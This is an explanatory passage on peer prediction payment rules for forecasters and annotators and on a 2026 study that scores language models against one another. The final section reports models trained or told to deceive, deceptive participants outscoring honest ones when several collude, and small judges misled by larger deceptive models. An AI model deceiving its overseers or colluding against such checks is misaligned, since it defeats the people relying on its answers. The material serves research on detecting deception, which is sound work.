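Forecasts are useful for testing these rules because the outcomes eventually become known. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks. Some earned more for accurately predicting what a separate team of proven forecasters would say. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of people on flat pay, and not significantly worse than those of people whose pay depended on the real outcomes. But using proven forecasters made the scheme closer to checking against an expert than to comparing ordinary workers with each other.

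*The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting* (Mandal, Radanović and Parkes, 2020) tested correlated agreement on 891 Mechanical Turk workers. For a week, the workers forecast 18 events, such as whether Bitcoin would pass $6,500. One group's pay depended on the outcomes, another's on daily comparisons with other workers, and a third's on both. A fourth group's pay depended on the outcomes, but each worker also saw a daily ranking of how they did on agreement.

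Daily payments made people update their forecasts more often but did not make the forecasts more accurate. Average scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726, where 1 is perfect, and the differences were not significant. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.75. The workers apparently knew too little about these events for any payment rule to elicit much information.

### Whether pay reflects the quality of the work

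A rule can pay careful people more on average and still underpay many of them. Suppose two annotators each judge 20 replies, half of them good, under the rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated items. One reads carefully and is right 80% of the time, and the other guesses. If their partners are honest, the careful annotator gets the higher score about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring both against known answers would raise this to 98%.

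Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, use the term "measurement integrity" for how well rewards track the quality of each person's work. They point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F isn't the same as a B. Randomness in rewards also makes it harder for people to learn which behaviour is rewarded. Shnayder and Parkes, in *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, therefore simulated several scoring rules on three million assessments from the online course provider edX and compared how much the scores varied.

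Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four classmates' work on up to 15 assignments. The students reported honestly but differed in effort and in how generously they graded. The researchers calculated each student's reward under various rules and compared it with the accuracy of that student's grades.

The simplest method, which paid students for grading close to the average grade a piece of work received, worked best. After enough assignments, its rewards tracked accuracy almost perfectly. Most peer prediction rules did worse than paying for exact matches.

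But the simplest method was also easy to exploit. Students who expected an average grade of seven could rise in the rankings by moving every grade halfway towards seven. That would hide the difference between good and bad work, which the teacher needs to see. The researchers improved some peer prediction rules by adding a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. One of these tracked accuracy fairly well, and none of the manipulations they tried improved a student's rank on average.

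Data from four semesters of a university algorithms course gave noisier results, but the same five methods ranked highest. The "true" grades in that data came partly from a program that used the students' own grades, which probably favoured the methods based on averages.

### How thresholds and prizes reward dishonesty

Projects often pay a bonus to everyone who scores above a threshold, or a prize for the best score, as KINA does. Most peer prediction proofs concern only the average score, so they hold when pay rises in a straight line with the score. With a threshold or prize, expected pay depends on the chance of reaching a particular score, and dishonesty can improve that chance even while it lowers the average.

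*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* demonstrates this with two items. Suppose Ann and Ben judge the same two replies, and the project uses each reply as the unrelated item for the other. If both are right 80% of the time, half the replies are good and Ben is honest, Ann's average score over the two replies is:

| Ann's score | If she is honest | If she always says "good" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0% |
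| 0 | 72% | 100% |
| −1 | 5% | 0% |
| Average | 0.18 | 0 |

Ann should be honest if the project pays in proportion to the score, but if it pays a fixed bonus for any score of at least zero, she should always say "good", because that guarantees her the bonus.

High bonus thresholds can also reward dishonest answers. In the earlier example of the peer truth serum, 90% of replies are good, and a match on "bad" pays $3.85 while a match on "good" pays $1.35. Over ten replies, an honest annotator averages $11.70 and one who always says "bad" averages $10. But if the project gives a bonus only for totals of $15 or more, the honest annotator gets it 15% of the time and the one who always says "bad" gets it 25% of the time. Always saying "bad" earns less on average, but the pay varies more, so it reaches a high total more often.

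A rule avoids both problems if honesty gives the best chance of reaching every possible score:

Pr(honest score ≥ *t*) ≥ Pr(any other strategy's score ≥ *t*) for every *t*

This property is called stochastic dominance. The rule for ranking several replies, which Chen and colleagues published in 2026, has it when its assumptions hold. Other rules can acquire it if the project turns the score into a lottery for a single prize, with

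chance of winning = (score − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

In the two-reply example, Ann would win 59% of the time if she answered honestly and 50% if she always said "good". Since she can only win or lose, she does best by maximising her chance of winning, however much she values the prize.

The lottery makes the result depend much more on luck. Suppose a project pays for exact matches on 100 balanced replies. A careful annotator gets about 68 matches and a guesser about 50, so the careful one nearly always scores higher. With one lottery based on those totals, the guesser still wins half the time. The researchers measure this loss by sensitivity, the rise in average score with effort divided by the score's standard deviation. For exact matches on *n* items, a single lottery divides sensitivity by √*n*, or 10 in this example.

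Running a separate lottery for each of *K* groups of items and averaging the results raises sensitivity by a factor of √*K* compared with a single lottery. Even so, correlated agreement keeps only about half its original sensitivity.

The paper's other solution, enforced agreement, doesn't need a lottery. The project decides in advance how many times each answer may count. If it allows 50 "good" answers out of 100 and Ann gives 60, it changes ten of them to "bad" at random before paying her for matches. Ann then gains nothing by overusing the common answer, though this is guaranteed only for questions with two possible answers. In simulations with a bonus for roughly the top quarter of annotators, enforced agreement achieved a given level of effort more cheaply than the other rules, but the simulated annotators were all honest.

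Stochastic dominance also doesn't fully protect a contest from misreporting. It concerns only Ann's own score, but her rank also depends on her rivals' scores. If the project scores a rival against Ann's answers, she may be able to lower that score by misreporting. Scoring the competitors against people outside the contest would remove this motive.

### Annotators who consult the same AI model

Annotators who ask the same AI model for answers will agree without doing any work. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which up to 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models to cheat on a summarising task. That figure is old and comes from a writing task, so it only roughly indicates how common the practice is among annotators now.

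In the earlier example, half the replies are good and annotators are right 80% of the time. The rule that subtracts agreement on unrelated items pays honest annotators 18 cents per reply in that case. They average 50 cents if they all copy the same model, however inaccurate the model is, or if they all judge replies by length.

Copying the model's answers is a harder problem than judging by length, because someone who is alone in judging by length earns nothing from it. If the model is right 90% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators', a lone copier matches an honest partner on 74% of shared replies and earns 24 cents. Reading carefully is then no longer an equilibrium, because the first person to switch to copying earns more. Checks against known answers don't help, since the copier passes 90% of them and the careful reader passes 80%.

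The copied labels may be more accurate than honest ones. But the project could have bought them directly from the model for less than a cent each, and it has lost the independent judgement that would have revealed the model's mistakes.

*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* uses peer prediction to check what information an answer adds, rather than whether its wording is typical of AI. The method doesn't require training a detector, and it suits tasks where wording reveals little about whether AI was used.

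A project could apply the same principle by running the model on the replies and comparing annotators only on those that the model gave the same verdict. Within each group, annotators who copy the model all give the same answer, so they agree as often on unrelated replies as on shared ones and earn nothing. Careful annotators still earn money because they notice some of the model's mistakes.

But a better model leaves less to reward. If it is right 90% of the time, honest pay falls from 18 cents to 6.5, as it does whenever one answer is rare. The project also has to guess which model annotators are using. If two annotators share a different model, they may still agree more often than the project's model predicts and be paid for it.

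### Scoring language models against one another

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score the models' own answers. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The second participant's score is

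log Pr(target answer | source answer) − log Pr(target answer)

where the source is the answer being scored and the target is the one the expert predicts. If the source raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, it scores 0.92 using natural logarithms. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, it scores −0.69. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer, only to recognise when one answer makes another more likely.

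The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer prediction to rank answers from four copies of the original model, one of which was told to deceive. Training the damaged model to prefer the high-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the direct verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

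The same training had little effect on an undamaged model. It seems to restore truthfulness that a model has lost, but there is no sign that it teaches a model to answer questions it previously got wrong.

Peer prediction was best at detecting deception when the expert was much smaller than the participants. Direct judging was worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a misleading source does more damage to a weak expert, and so loses more points, because a weak expert relies on the source while a strong one can work out the answer alone.

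The advantage disappears with larger experts. The researchers also measured how well each method's scores tracked correct answers from participants with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of zero means the scores don't track correctness.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
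| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The correlation between average score and average accuracy across topics also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

Like people, models can agree on falsehoods. With a seven-billion-parameter expert and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. The method was more robust with a 360-million-parameter expert, but the results were inconsistent when three of the four participants were deceptive. The proof of honesty assumes that the other participants are honest, and it doesn't cover collusion. Models trained on similar data may also share mistakes without colluding,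 as annotators do when they copy the same AI.

In most of the deception tests, the researchers told the models to deceive, though they got similar results with a model that ordinary training on human feedback had taught to mislead people. The largest participant in their main deception tests had 27 billion parameters. They used a 405-billion-parameter model only to check that stronger models score higher, so the method's resistance to deception by the most capable models remains untested.

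Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several candidates on tasks with known answers. This should work if those tasks resemble the ones the project can't check. If they are easier, the project may choose too strong an expert and reward wrong answers on the harder ones.
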